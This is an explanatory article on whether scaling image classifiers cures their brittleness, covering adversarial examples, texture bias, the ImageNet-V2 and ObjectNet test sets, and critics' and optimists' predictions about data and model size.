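# Predictions that scaling would not fix the brittleness of vision models

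## Image classifiers and three ways they break

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "fire engine". Since 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Between 2013 and 2021 researchers found that these networks, despite high scores on standard tests, made mistakes when pictures were changed in ways that would not trouble a person, a tendency called brittleness. Some researchers predicted that brittleness would outlast scaling, which means training ever larger networks on ever more pictures.

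### Training, testing and the meaning of a score

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. The network turns the grid into a score for every label on its list, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Training starts from arbitrary parameters. A program feeds the network a batch of photographs that people have labelled and uses a formula, called the loss, to measure how far the scores are from the right answers. It then uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss, nudges them all, and repeats the process with many thousands of batches. Nobody specifies which features to look for, such as the shape of a cat's ear, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

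Much of the research on brittleness uses two collections of labelled pictures. The smaller is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images, 6,000 for each of ten classes such as airplane and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, so experiments take little compute. Researchers who study attacks have relied on CIFAR-10 heavily.

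ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 photographs under 21,841 headings by August 2014. Its makers queried image search engines for each heading, in several languages, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture matched its heading. When the organisers of the annual ImageNet competition checked 1,500 of their test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. In research papers, "ImageNet" usually means the competition's subset, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most researchers use the validation images as their test set.

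Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. ImageNet results use two versions, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines through their errors. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among the five highest. The gap can be large, since 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Accuracy figures below are top-1 unless marked otherwise.

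A classifier's test score is an estimate of how well it will do on new pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculated that with 10,000 test images, chance alone moves the score by at most about one percentage point either way. This calculation assumes that future pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, so it does not apply when they come from a different one.

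### Newly gathered photographs, misleading textures and adversarial examples

Recht and colleagues tested whether ImageNet classifiers would do as well on new photos collected in much the same way as the originals. They took Flickr pictures uploaded in roughly the same years as ImageNet's and followed the original labelling instructions to build a new test set, now known as ImageNet-V2. The best network in their study scored 83% on the old images and 72% on the new ones. The new photos had not been altered, and an 11-point drop is far too large to be due to chance. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is usually called distribution shift. The shift here was small, and later test sets such as ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes, made it larger.

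The second failure is that networks can learn to recognize objects by texture instead of shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant in one picture. People see a cat with an odd coat. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave 63.9% of its confidence to "Indian elephant", and its top three answers included no cats. In ordinary photographs cats have cat fur and elephants have elephant skin, so a network that relies on texture alone can still score well on a standard test.

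Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the third failure in deep image networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled correctly, and changed the pixels so slightly that the copies were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet labelled every altered copy shown in the paper "ostrich". The researchers named such pictures adversarial examples.

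Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a large network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The routine uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the pixels and keeps the parameters fixed. It succeeded on every image they tried, in AlexNet and in networks for handwritten digits and frames from YouTube videos. Across 64 AlexNet examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps an ordinary image file uses for each colour.

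Two further experiments made the finding hard to dismiss as a fluke. Szegedy and colleagues compared their changes with random noise. Digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still got the right label 51% of the time, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. They also split a training set of 60,000 digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples built against a network from the first half, once strengthened a little, raised the error of a network from the second half to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. So the weakness did not belong to one network or one sample of data, and an attacker could prepare an image on one model and use it on another. (The transfer was far from perfect. Without the strengthening, the error on the second network was only 5.9%.)

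### Perturbation budgets

An attacker who can change an image without limit can fool any network, so a test of resistance has to fix in advance how much may change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as the first step of any defence. The limit is called the perturbation budget, and the most common one for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in the image at once. To most people the result looks like the same image, perhaps a little grainier.

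*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that such small shifts matter because their effects add up. If part of a network multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of average size 0.01 and sums the results, an attacker can move every value by 8/255 (0.031) in whichever direction raises the sum. The total then rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96, which can be enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same size typically changes the total by less than 0.02, because it pushes some terms up and others down and they mostly cancel. On this account, the attack works because there are so many inputs, and the network doesn't need to have any unusual features. The paper supported this explanation with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that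 increases the loss.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can measure this directly, because with 17 possible values for each number, a CIFAR-10 image has roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 possible versions. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images that are still labelled correctly, so a published figure can be too high but not too low. Many early defences looked good only because the attacks on them were weak. To prevent this, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, with limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They chose limits at which the true label should not change, and they describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient,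 since an attacker might also rotate or recolour an image.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tested a network with ordinary training that scored 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack at 8/255. For every test image that the network classified correctly, the attack found a nearby copy that it got wrong. The researchers judged that, after more than a decade of work, neural networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

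### Average-case and worst-case failure

A drop in accuracy on new Flickr photographs and a drop under attack measure different things. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines the difference as one between average-case and worst-case performance. For a classifier f, an image x and its true label y, average-case performance is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c, such as fog or motion blur, drawn about as often as they occur in life. Worst-case performance replaces the average with a minimum over every change within the budget, which represents an adversary who has studied the classifier and picks the most damaging change.

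Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a network is tested on a thousand slightly altered copies of each photograph and mislabels exactly one copy of each. Its average-case accuracy is 99.9%, and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. If training fixed nine in ten of these errors, so that only one photograph in ten still had a mislabeled copy, average-case accuracy would rise only to 99.99%, while worst-case accuracy would rise to 90%.

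Which measure matters depends on who supplies the pictures. Nobody chooses holiday photos to fool the phone that sorts them, and an occasional error does little harm. But some people try to get banned images past the content filters on social platforms, and they need only one copy to get through. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that people can craft images that evade such a filter while the banned content stays obvious to any human viewer.

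New test photographs measure average-case performance, while adversarial examples measure the worst case. The cat in elephant skin is closer to the average case. The picture is artificial and unusual, but its makers did not search for the version that would most confuse a given network, and every model gets the same one. Even among tests without an adversary, success on one kind does not reliably carry over to another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts, which alter existing photographs, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs from a new source.

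### Data, parameters and computation

"Scaling" can mean increasing the number of training examples, the number of parameters, or the computation spent on training, and people often conflate the three. Training computation is roughly the number of images processed, counting repeats, times the computation needed per image, which rises with the number of parameters. A network that goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million different training images 90 times processes 115 million images. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) varies model size and the number of images processed separately, and derives the computation from the two.

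Making a model larger without adding training data does not always make it more robust. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports tests of ordinary classifiers of increasing size on shifted data. Size had no effect on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. On a set of satellite images, going from a 50-layer to a 101-layer network helped, but larger networks brought no further improvement. Taori and colleagues found that more varied training data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, but some models trained on 100 times as much data as ImageNet contains were no more robust than their accuracy on unshifted images predicted.

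The main defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves results less in adversarial training than in standard training. How the computation is divided also matters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) concluded from 238 training runs that an earlier record-holding network was too large for its computing budget, and matched its robustness with 20% less computation.

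Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, to see how robustness varied with training data and parameter count. They tested the models against visible changes to the image, such as overlaid geometric patterns. Ten times more data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times more parameters with a fall of 13.4 points. These figures don't separate the effects of data and parameters, because larger models also tended to have larger datasets (the correlation was 0.59) and the models differed in design and training method. One family, DINOv2, was more robust than models trained on about 155 times as much data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute in part to careful selection of its training images.

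Most of the evidence on scale is hard to interpret because models grew enormously between 2013 and 2026 while their developers also changed the source of the images, the training objective and the architecture, often all at once. A better score from a bigger model shows only that at least one of these changes helped. For new photographs, texture and adversarial examples alike, we therefore need to establish whether the failure shrank as models grew and, if it did, whether more data, more parameters or more computation was the cause.

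## What researchers said scale would not fix

Between 2017 and 2021, critics of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) published a series of papers on brittleness, but only some of them predicted that scaling would fail. Some wrote only that the models of their day were brittle, which later progress cannot make false. Others wrote that the remedies people had tried, including larger datasets, did little. That is a prediction only if the writer expected it to hold for datasets nobody had built yet. A few went further and claimed that no amount of data or size would be enough.

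### Reports about the models of the day

In *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, a feature for the journal Nature, Heaven (2019) quoted François Chollet, an AI engineer at Google: "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks." Chollet was probably ruling out only repairs that leave the basic method unchanged, because the article goes on to describe his proposal to add reasoning to pattern matching, for instance by having networks write their own algorithms. Heaven wrote that nobody had a fix "for the moment".

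Heaven's other interviewees talked mostly about causes. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that networks lack a good model of how to pick out what matters. A person recognises a lion by its ears, tail and mane, and so ignores a few altered pixels. Bengio wanted systems to learn by exploring and experimenting in rich environments, which calls for a different kind of data and leaves open what more of the existing kind would do. Heaven also described adversarial training, an attempt to solve the problem with more data, and reported a warning from Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and his colleagues that training a network to withstand one kind of attack could weaken it against others. Neither Heaven nor the people he quoted predicted the behaviour of much larger image models.

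Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that "existing massive datasets" were not enough to ensure robustness. Their example was driving, where models trained on internet data and petabytes of road recordings still failed on rare scenes. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should disregard one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They thought robustness to such rare cases might become even harder to achieve as systems moved into more complex settings.

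The word "existing" limits the claim, however, and the paper does not predict that scale would fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors noted that data and parameter count largely shaped how well many systems performed. They recommended that researchers create highly unusual data sources, because a system with more experience of strange situations can be more robust. They also gave each research problem one of three grades for tractability. Rare events and adversarial attacks both received the middle grade, which meant that they expected reliable and continual progress.

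### Marcus and the training space

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the field "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits of deep learning, and nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far". He also limited his claim about adversarial examples to the present, writing that no robust solution had been found in the four years since Szegedy and colleagues reported them. His other examples of fooled networks included a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle and a parking sign covered in stickers that a captioning system described as a refrigerator.

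The argument behind the list does bear on the future. Marcus distinguished interpolation (giving answers for cases between known examples) from extrapolation (giving answers for cases beyond them). He illustrated the difference with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, written in binary. All the training examples were even. The networks then handled new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example.

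The network was trained only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary, so nothing in training pushed it to switch on the last output digit. Given 15 (1111), it produced 14 (1110). Marcus tried adding more units and more layers, and neither helped. More even numbers would not have helped either. Training on a few odd numbers might have, but then odd numbers would no longer have been outside the training data.

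This is evidence that size alone cannot make up for what the training data leave out. It is less clear how far this applies to photographs, because Marcus gave no way to tell whether a given picture falls within the range that the training pictures cover. He granted that convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, had solved one version of the problem by helping networks recognize an object wherever it appears in the frame. He also thought that altering the training examples to broaden their range worked better for two-dimensional images than for language. He conceded that with infinite data and computation "there might be little need for any other technique". He was mainly arguing against the idea that deep learning would be a general solution to artificial intelligence, and he did not predict how image classifiers would perform with a thousand times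 more data.

In 2017 Chollet published *The limitations of deep learning* on the blog of Keras, the software library he wrote, and used adversarial examples as evidence of brittleness. According to a reader's notes, *The limitations of deep learning, and its future*, he said that deeper networks and larger training sets "can only superficially palliate some of these issues". He reasoned that a deep network represents one smooth geometric transformation of its data, and that most programs people might want a machine to learn cannot take that form. This is a limit on deep learning as a whole. It applies to brittle image classifiers only if robust object recognition is one of the programs that no smooth transformation can express, and the passage does not show whether it is.

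### Shortcuts that survive in larger datasets

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the claim about dataset size more directly. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change, and gives examples from many fields. One network recognised cows on grassland but missed them on beaches. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it relied partly on identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and on how common pneumonia was there.

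Their own small experiment shows why more data may not help. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the stars and moons could appear elsewhere. All three rules would also have correctly sorted a million more pictures with the original layout, so the extra data would not have favoured shape.

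Geirhos and colleagues concluded from such cases that opportunities for shortcuts were "by no means disappearing" when a dataset grew by some orders of magnitude, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Elsewhere they wrote that these opportunities "rarely disappear by adding more data". This claim is general enough to cover datasets larger than those of 2020, so it is a prediction, though "rarely" allows for exceptions. The stars and moons example shows that shortcuts can survive in a larger dataset, but not how often real datasets grow without also becoming more varied.

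The paper's conclusion says that overcoming shortcut learning entirely "may potentially be impossible", which sounds stronger but is not about scale. Geirhos and his co-authors regarded shortcuts as a trait of learning systems in general, including animals, and described laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. They were also fairly hopeful about remedies other than size. Researchers had already reduced texture bias and vulnerability to attack by changing the training data so that a particular shortcut stopped working. Changing the loss function was another possible remedy, because the usual one lets a network stop learning once it has found a simple rule that predicts the label.

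### The combinatorial explosion

*Deep Nets* (2018), by Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu, vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University, makes the most developed argument that data would run out. Yuille and Liu called this part of their paper speculative.

1. Pictures can vary in an enormous number of ways. A graphics program that draws a single object needs about 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and surface texture. With 1,000 possible values for each setting, it can produce 1,000 to the power of 13, or 10^39, different images. Several objects that partly hide one another multiply the number again.
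2. The usual way of training and testing a model assumes that the data are a random sample large enough to represent everything the model will meet.
3. Deep networks interpolate well between the patterns in their training data, but cannot go far beyond them.
4. A network that copes with the real world would therefore need a dataset that grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and nobody can build one. The 10^39 images are about 10^30 times as many as any dataset of the time contained.
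5. People manage with far less. At 30 images a second, a person sees roughly a billion a year. Some other method must therefore work.

Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu concluded that methods like deep networks "in their current forms" were "highly unlikely" to cope with the combinatorial explosion of possible images, and that datasets might never be large enough to train or even test them. They favoured compositional models instead, which represent an object explicitly as parts that combine according to rules, so that a system can interpret arrangements that were not in its training data.

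The argument depends almost entirely on its third step, which Yuille and Liu supported with a test in which a standard object detector searched for a sofa in computer-generated scenes. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. From one side, the detector scored 1.0 with the camera raised 30 degrees and 0.1 with it raised 60 degrees. They also cited CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to block bots, on which a compositional model had done much better than deep networks.

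But a failure at one camera angle does not show that a network must be trained on every combination of angle, light and texture. If a network could learn the effect of each of the 13 settings separately, it would need about 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 images. If it had to be trained on combinations, but could fill in the gaps between ten well-spaced values of each setting, it would need 10^13 images, about 450 times the 22 billion in the largest training set that Zimmerli and colleagues examined. So the number of images needed ranges from trivial to impossible, depending on how networks generalise. Yuille and Liu acknowledged this uncertainty, calling it an open question whether deep networks can learn features that separate the properties of a scene.

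Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had raised a narrower version of the same worry in a 2017 paper that Marcus quoted. Hinton and two colleagues wrote that convolutional networks might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise", because they would need either exponentially more feature detectors or exponentially more labelled pictures to handle new viewpoints.

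Of all the critics, Yuille and Liu came closest to claiming that there was a ceiling on the robustness of vision models in particular, but they qualified the claim. They exempted some tasks, such as medical imaging, where they expected deep networks to be very successful because the surroundings vary little (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum). They thought that every vision algorithm was vulnerable to adversarial examples and that most other algorithms would be easier to attack than deep networks. They also expected deep networks to be part of the eventual solution, and complained that people often told them deep networks could never do things that Yuille and Liu already knew the networks could do.

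### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on what people know about a problem. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers had once looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but by 2019 neural networks with very little built-in structure had replaced those methods.

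According to Sutton, building in human knowledge always helps at first but later holds progress back. He concluded that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only search and learning, the general methods that can discover such things. This contradicts Yuille and Liu's remedy, since a compositional model is built on ideas about objects and their parts.

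Sutton's essay does not contradict their forecast, however. He mentions neither robustness nor adversarial examples and gives no dates. His argument is about computation, and he does not claim that enlarging the networks of 2019 would make them reliable. A new learning method that made better use of cheap computation would fit his lesson just as well. The program-writing systems that Chollet wanted probably would too, if they improved by searching through more candidate programs.

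Gwern Branwen did connect scale to robustness in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020, since revised), an online essay prompted by the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples although nobody had designed it to. Branwen expected this pattern to hold generally, with networks showing "ever more human-like performance, generalization, and robustness" as they trained on more and harder tasks.

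Branwen's essay also offers a mechanism, which starts from the same observation as the work on shortcuts. Branwen argues that a large network behaves like a huge collection of smaller models. Those that memorise examples or rely on superficial features are the quickest to learn, so they dominate when the data, model or computation is too small. They lose this advantage as the data grow. Memorising a few thousand sums takes less room than representing the rules of addition, but no model can memorise every sum on the internet, so at some point doing the arithmetic becomes the most compact way to predict the data. As evidence from another field, he cited game-playing agents that did worse on unfamiliar levels when trained on hundreds of levels but began to generalise when trained on thousands.

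This argument works best against memorisation, because a table of memorised answers has to grow with the data. A rule such as "grass means cow" takes up no more of a network's capacity at a billion pictures than at a thousand, and only pictures that contradict it, such as cows on beaches, can make it a poor rule to learn. Branwen required the data to be varied as well as big. The essay is therefore closer to Geirhos and colleagues than its tone suggests, because both accounts imply that a billion near-copies would achieve little. They disagree about whether collections become varied enough as they grow. Adversarial examples are a harder case for the optimistic side, since ordinary photographs contain almost none of the changes that an attacker would compute against a particular network.

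Most of the evidence in Branwen's essay came from language and games. For images, Branwen pointed to a few classifiers that had become more robust and made more human-like errors after training at large scale. Branwen's argument gave no figure or date for robustness.

### What would count against each claim

| Source | Claim about scale | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Deep learning has no general way to go beyond its training space | An ordinary network that succeeds where its training data held the deciding feature constant, as with odd numbers after only even ones |
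| Chollet | More layers and data give only superficial relief | Failures falling to about the human rate from more layers and data alone |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Shortcuts rarely disappear as datasets grow | Reliance on a known shortcut, such as background or texture, vanishing as data grow by orders of magnitude and nothing else changes |
| Yuille and Liu | Networks in their 2018 form probably cannot cope with combinations of viewpoint, light, background and overlap | Such a network, after training on a number of images that people can actually collect, matching people on combinations it never met |
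| Hendrycks and colleagues | The datasets of 2021 were not enough | A model trained only on data from 2021 or earlier that handles rare road scenes reliably |
| Sutton | General methods that use more computation win in the long run | A vision system with built-in knowledge of objects that keeps its lead as computation grows |
| Branwen | Robustness grows with scale and variety | Robustness levelling off while data, variety, parameters and computation all keep rising |

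Partial improvement would support some of these claims and weaken others. Suppose that a network's excess errors on unfamiliar photographs, compared with people's, halved with every tenfold increase in data. Branwen would be right that scale helps, and Geirhos and colleagues would look too pessimistic if the same training runs showed networks relying less on shortcuts. But cutting the excess from 10% to 0.1% would take more than four million times as much data, and Yuille and Liu could fairly answer that nobody will ever collect it.

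## New test sets: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

The critics' predictions were about pictures unlike the ones a model trained on. ImageNet's own test images can't be used to check them, because the same people gathered those images in the same way as the training images. In 2019 three research groups built new test sets from unaltered photographs that fit ImageNet's labels. The ImageNet-V2 group repeated ImageNet's procedure as closely as it could, the ObjectNet group had people photograph household objects in unusual positions, and the ImageNet-A group kept only photographs that an existing network got wrong. The models in these first tests date from 2012 to 2020, and CLIP-style models have since scored far higher on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

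### ImageNet-V2: repeating the original procedure

Recht and colleagues checked their Flickr candidates by showing Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 pictures and asking them to select every one that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its label.

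The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for the old test set. They drew ten new pictures per class so that the new set had the same mix of frequencies as the old one. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

They tested more than 60 models on the new photos, and nearly all lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows five of these models. The last column is each model's error rate on the new photos divided by its error rate on the old ones.

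| Model | Original ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 1.17 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.29 |
| VGG-19 (2014) | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 1.48 |
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.52 |
| PNASNet-5 (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.63 |

One possible cause had nothing to do with the photographs. Researchers had tuned their designs against the same test images for years, so part of the progress on ImageNet might have been progress on those particular images. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. Instead the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the newer networks lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues summarised the pattern in a straight line:

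accuracy on new photos = 1.11 × accuracy on old photos − 20.2

The slope is 1.11, so each point gained on ImageNet brought slightly more than a point on the new set. A parallel experiment with 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures gave a steeper slope of 1.69. The best network lost 2.9 points on the new pictures, and the weakest method lost 12.5.

Better models did lose less accuracy on the new photos, but the line implies slow progress. The gap it predicts is 20.2 − 0.11 × accuracy on the old photos, so a gain of ten points on ImageNet removes only about one point of the gap. A model with a perfect score on the old photos would still get about 9% of the new ones wrong. The ratio of the error rate on the new photos to the error rate on the old ones got worse, rising from 1.29 for AlexNet to 1.63 for PNASNet-5.

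A straight line cannot hold all the way up the scale, however, and Recht and colleagues got a better fit after stretching the accuracies so that the step from 98% to 99% counts for more than the step from 50% to 51%. They offered a toy model of how such a pattern could arise, with a warning not to take it for the true explanation. Every picture has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

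Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a higher μ. On the stretched scale, accuracies on an easy and a hard set then fall on a straight line, and each classifier's skill determines its place on the line. In this model, a good classifier loses fewer points than a mediocre one only because fewer pictures are borderline for it. A shrinking gap therefore does not necessarily mean that newer networks have any special resistance to change.

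### How much of the ImageNet-V2 drop survives

Recht and colleagues already suspected that their new photos were slightly harder than the old ones. From the same pool of candidates they built two easier sets, all with correct labels. Compared with the old photos, accuracy was only 3.2 points lower on average on a set limited to pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the most frequently selected pictures. The choice among three reasonable ways of picking photos thus changed scores by about 14 points, as much as the spread among the convolutional networks designed after AlexNet.

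Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the main set was harder than it looked. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of a picture's selection frequency, and the noise does not cancel out. The paper compares the problem to matching two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. Those coins have the same record as the first pile, but they would still land tails about half the time if flipped again.

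The raw Flickr pool corresponds to pile B. It contains many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already cleaned it, so a Flickr picture with a high score is more often a doubtful one that scored well by chance. In a simplified version of the calculation, n workers judge each picture, and two numbers α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. A share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set then resembles ImageNet, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, these shares are 71% and 29%.

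Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture. Recht and colleagues had found averages of 71% for the old photos and 73% for the new ones. The new averages were 85.2% for the old photos and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new photos were less plain. Reweighting the new photos to match the old ones cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and two ways of correcting for the noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points and then to 3.6, give or take 1.5. To test their explanation, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the original matching with five workers per picture instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if their explanation was right.

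Engstrom and colleagues therefore attribute about eight of the twelve points to harder pictures. Whether those eight points count as brittleness depends on how hard the pictures are for people. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified the old and new photos about equally well. If that is right, people who look carefully can still recognize the pictures that crowd workers select less often, and most of the original drop is a failure of the networks. The drop is 3.6 points at equal selection frequency, but it is probably much closer to 11.7 when the networks are compared with careful people.

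### ObjectNet: familiar objects in unfamiliar positions

People put photographs on Flickr because they want to share them, so chairs tend to stand upright and teapots tend to sit on tables. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to remove such regularities. They had 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers photograph objects in their own homes with a phone app. The app randomly chose an object the worker had to hand, a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. It then drew a box on the screen with the relevant faces labelled, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the real object until it lined up. The workers saw no example pictures, except rough sketches for forks and spoons, so that they would not look for a typical chair.

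The researchers collected 95,824 pictures for ObjectNet and threw out about 48% of them, partly because many workers who lacked an object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The final set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. It comes with no training images, and its licence forbids training on it.

Six leading networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of the 113 shared classes than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 got 29% right, while people scored about 95% in a pilot study with seven participants. Newer networks did better on both sets, but Barbu and colleagues found that the gap stayed roughly constant, without the modest narrowing that Recht and colleagues had found on ImageNet-V2.

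Because the app had recorded how each picture was set up, the researchers could see which changes lowered accuracy. They ranked the conditions within each class and averaged over classes. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. When they kept only the favourable conditions, performance recovered most of the way to its ImageNet level. This fits Yuille and Liu's worry about combinations of viewpoint and surroundings, since the objects were familiar and only their presentation was new.

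Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their own rule against training on ObjectNet. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, which raised its score on the shared classes from 29% to 39%. Sixteen pictures per class raised it to 45%, and 64 per class, half the dataset, raised it only to 50%. On other datasets, eight pictures per class typically add about 37 points. The result suggests that the network's earlier layers had not learned features that work across viewing angles. Because those layers were not retrained, the experiment does not show how a network trained on such pictures from the start would perform.

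The ObjectNet researchers concluded from these results that dataset size alone "is not enough because of rare events and biases". They cited evidence that performance grows only with the logarithm of dataset size, so each tenfold increase in data gives about the same gain. They expected the benefits of more data to saturate and thought the next large improvement might come from architectures that deal directly with viewpoint, rotation and background. Like Yuille and Liu, they made a forecast, but they tested no model trained on more than ImageNet.

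Ali Borji, a vision researcher, objected that ObjectNet mixed two tasks, finding the labelled object and recognising it. ImageNet pictures are mostly close-ups of one thing, while many ObjectNet pictures show a room with several things in it. A network that answers "table" for a picture of a teapot on a table may have recognised the table correctly but picked the wrong object. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures in the classes shared with ImageNet and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported. When the same code scored both versions, accuracy on bananas was 27% for the full pictures and 70% for the boxes.

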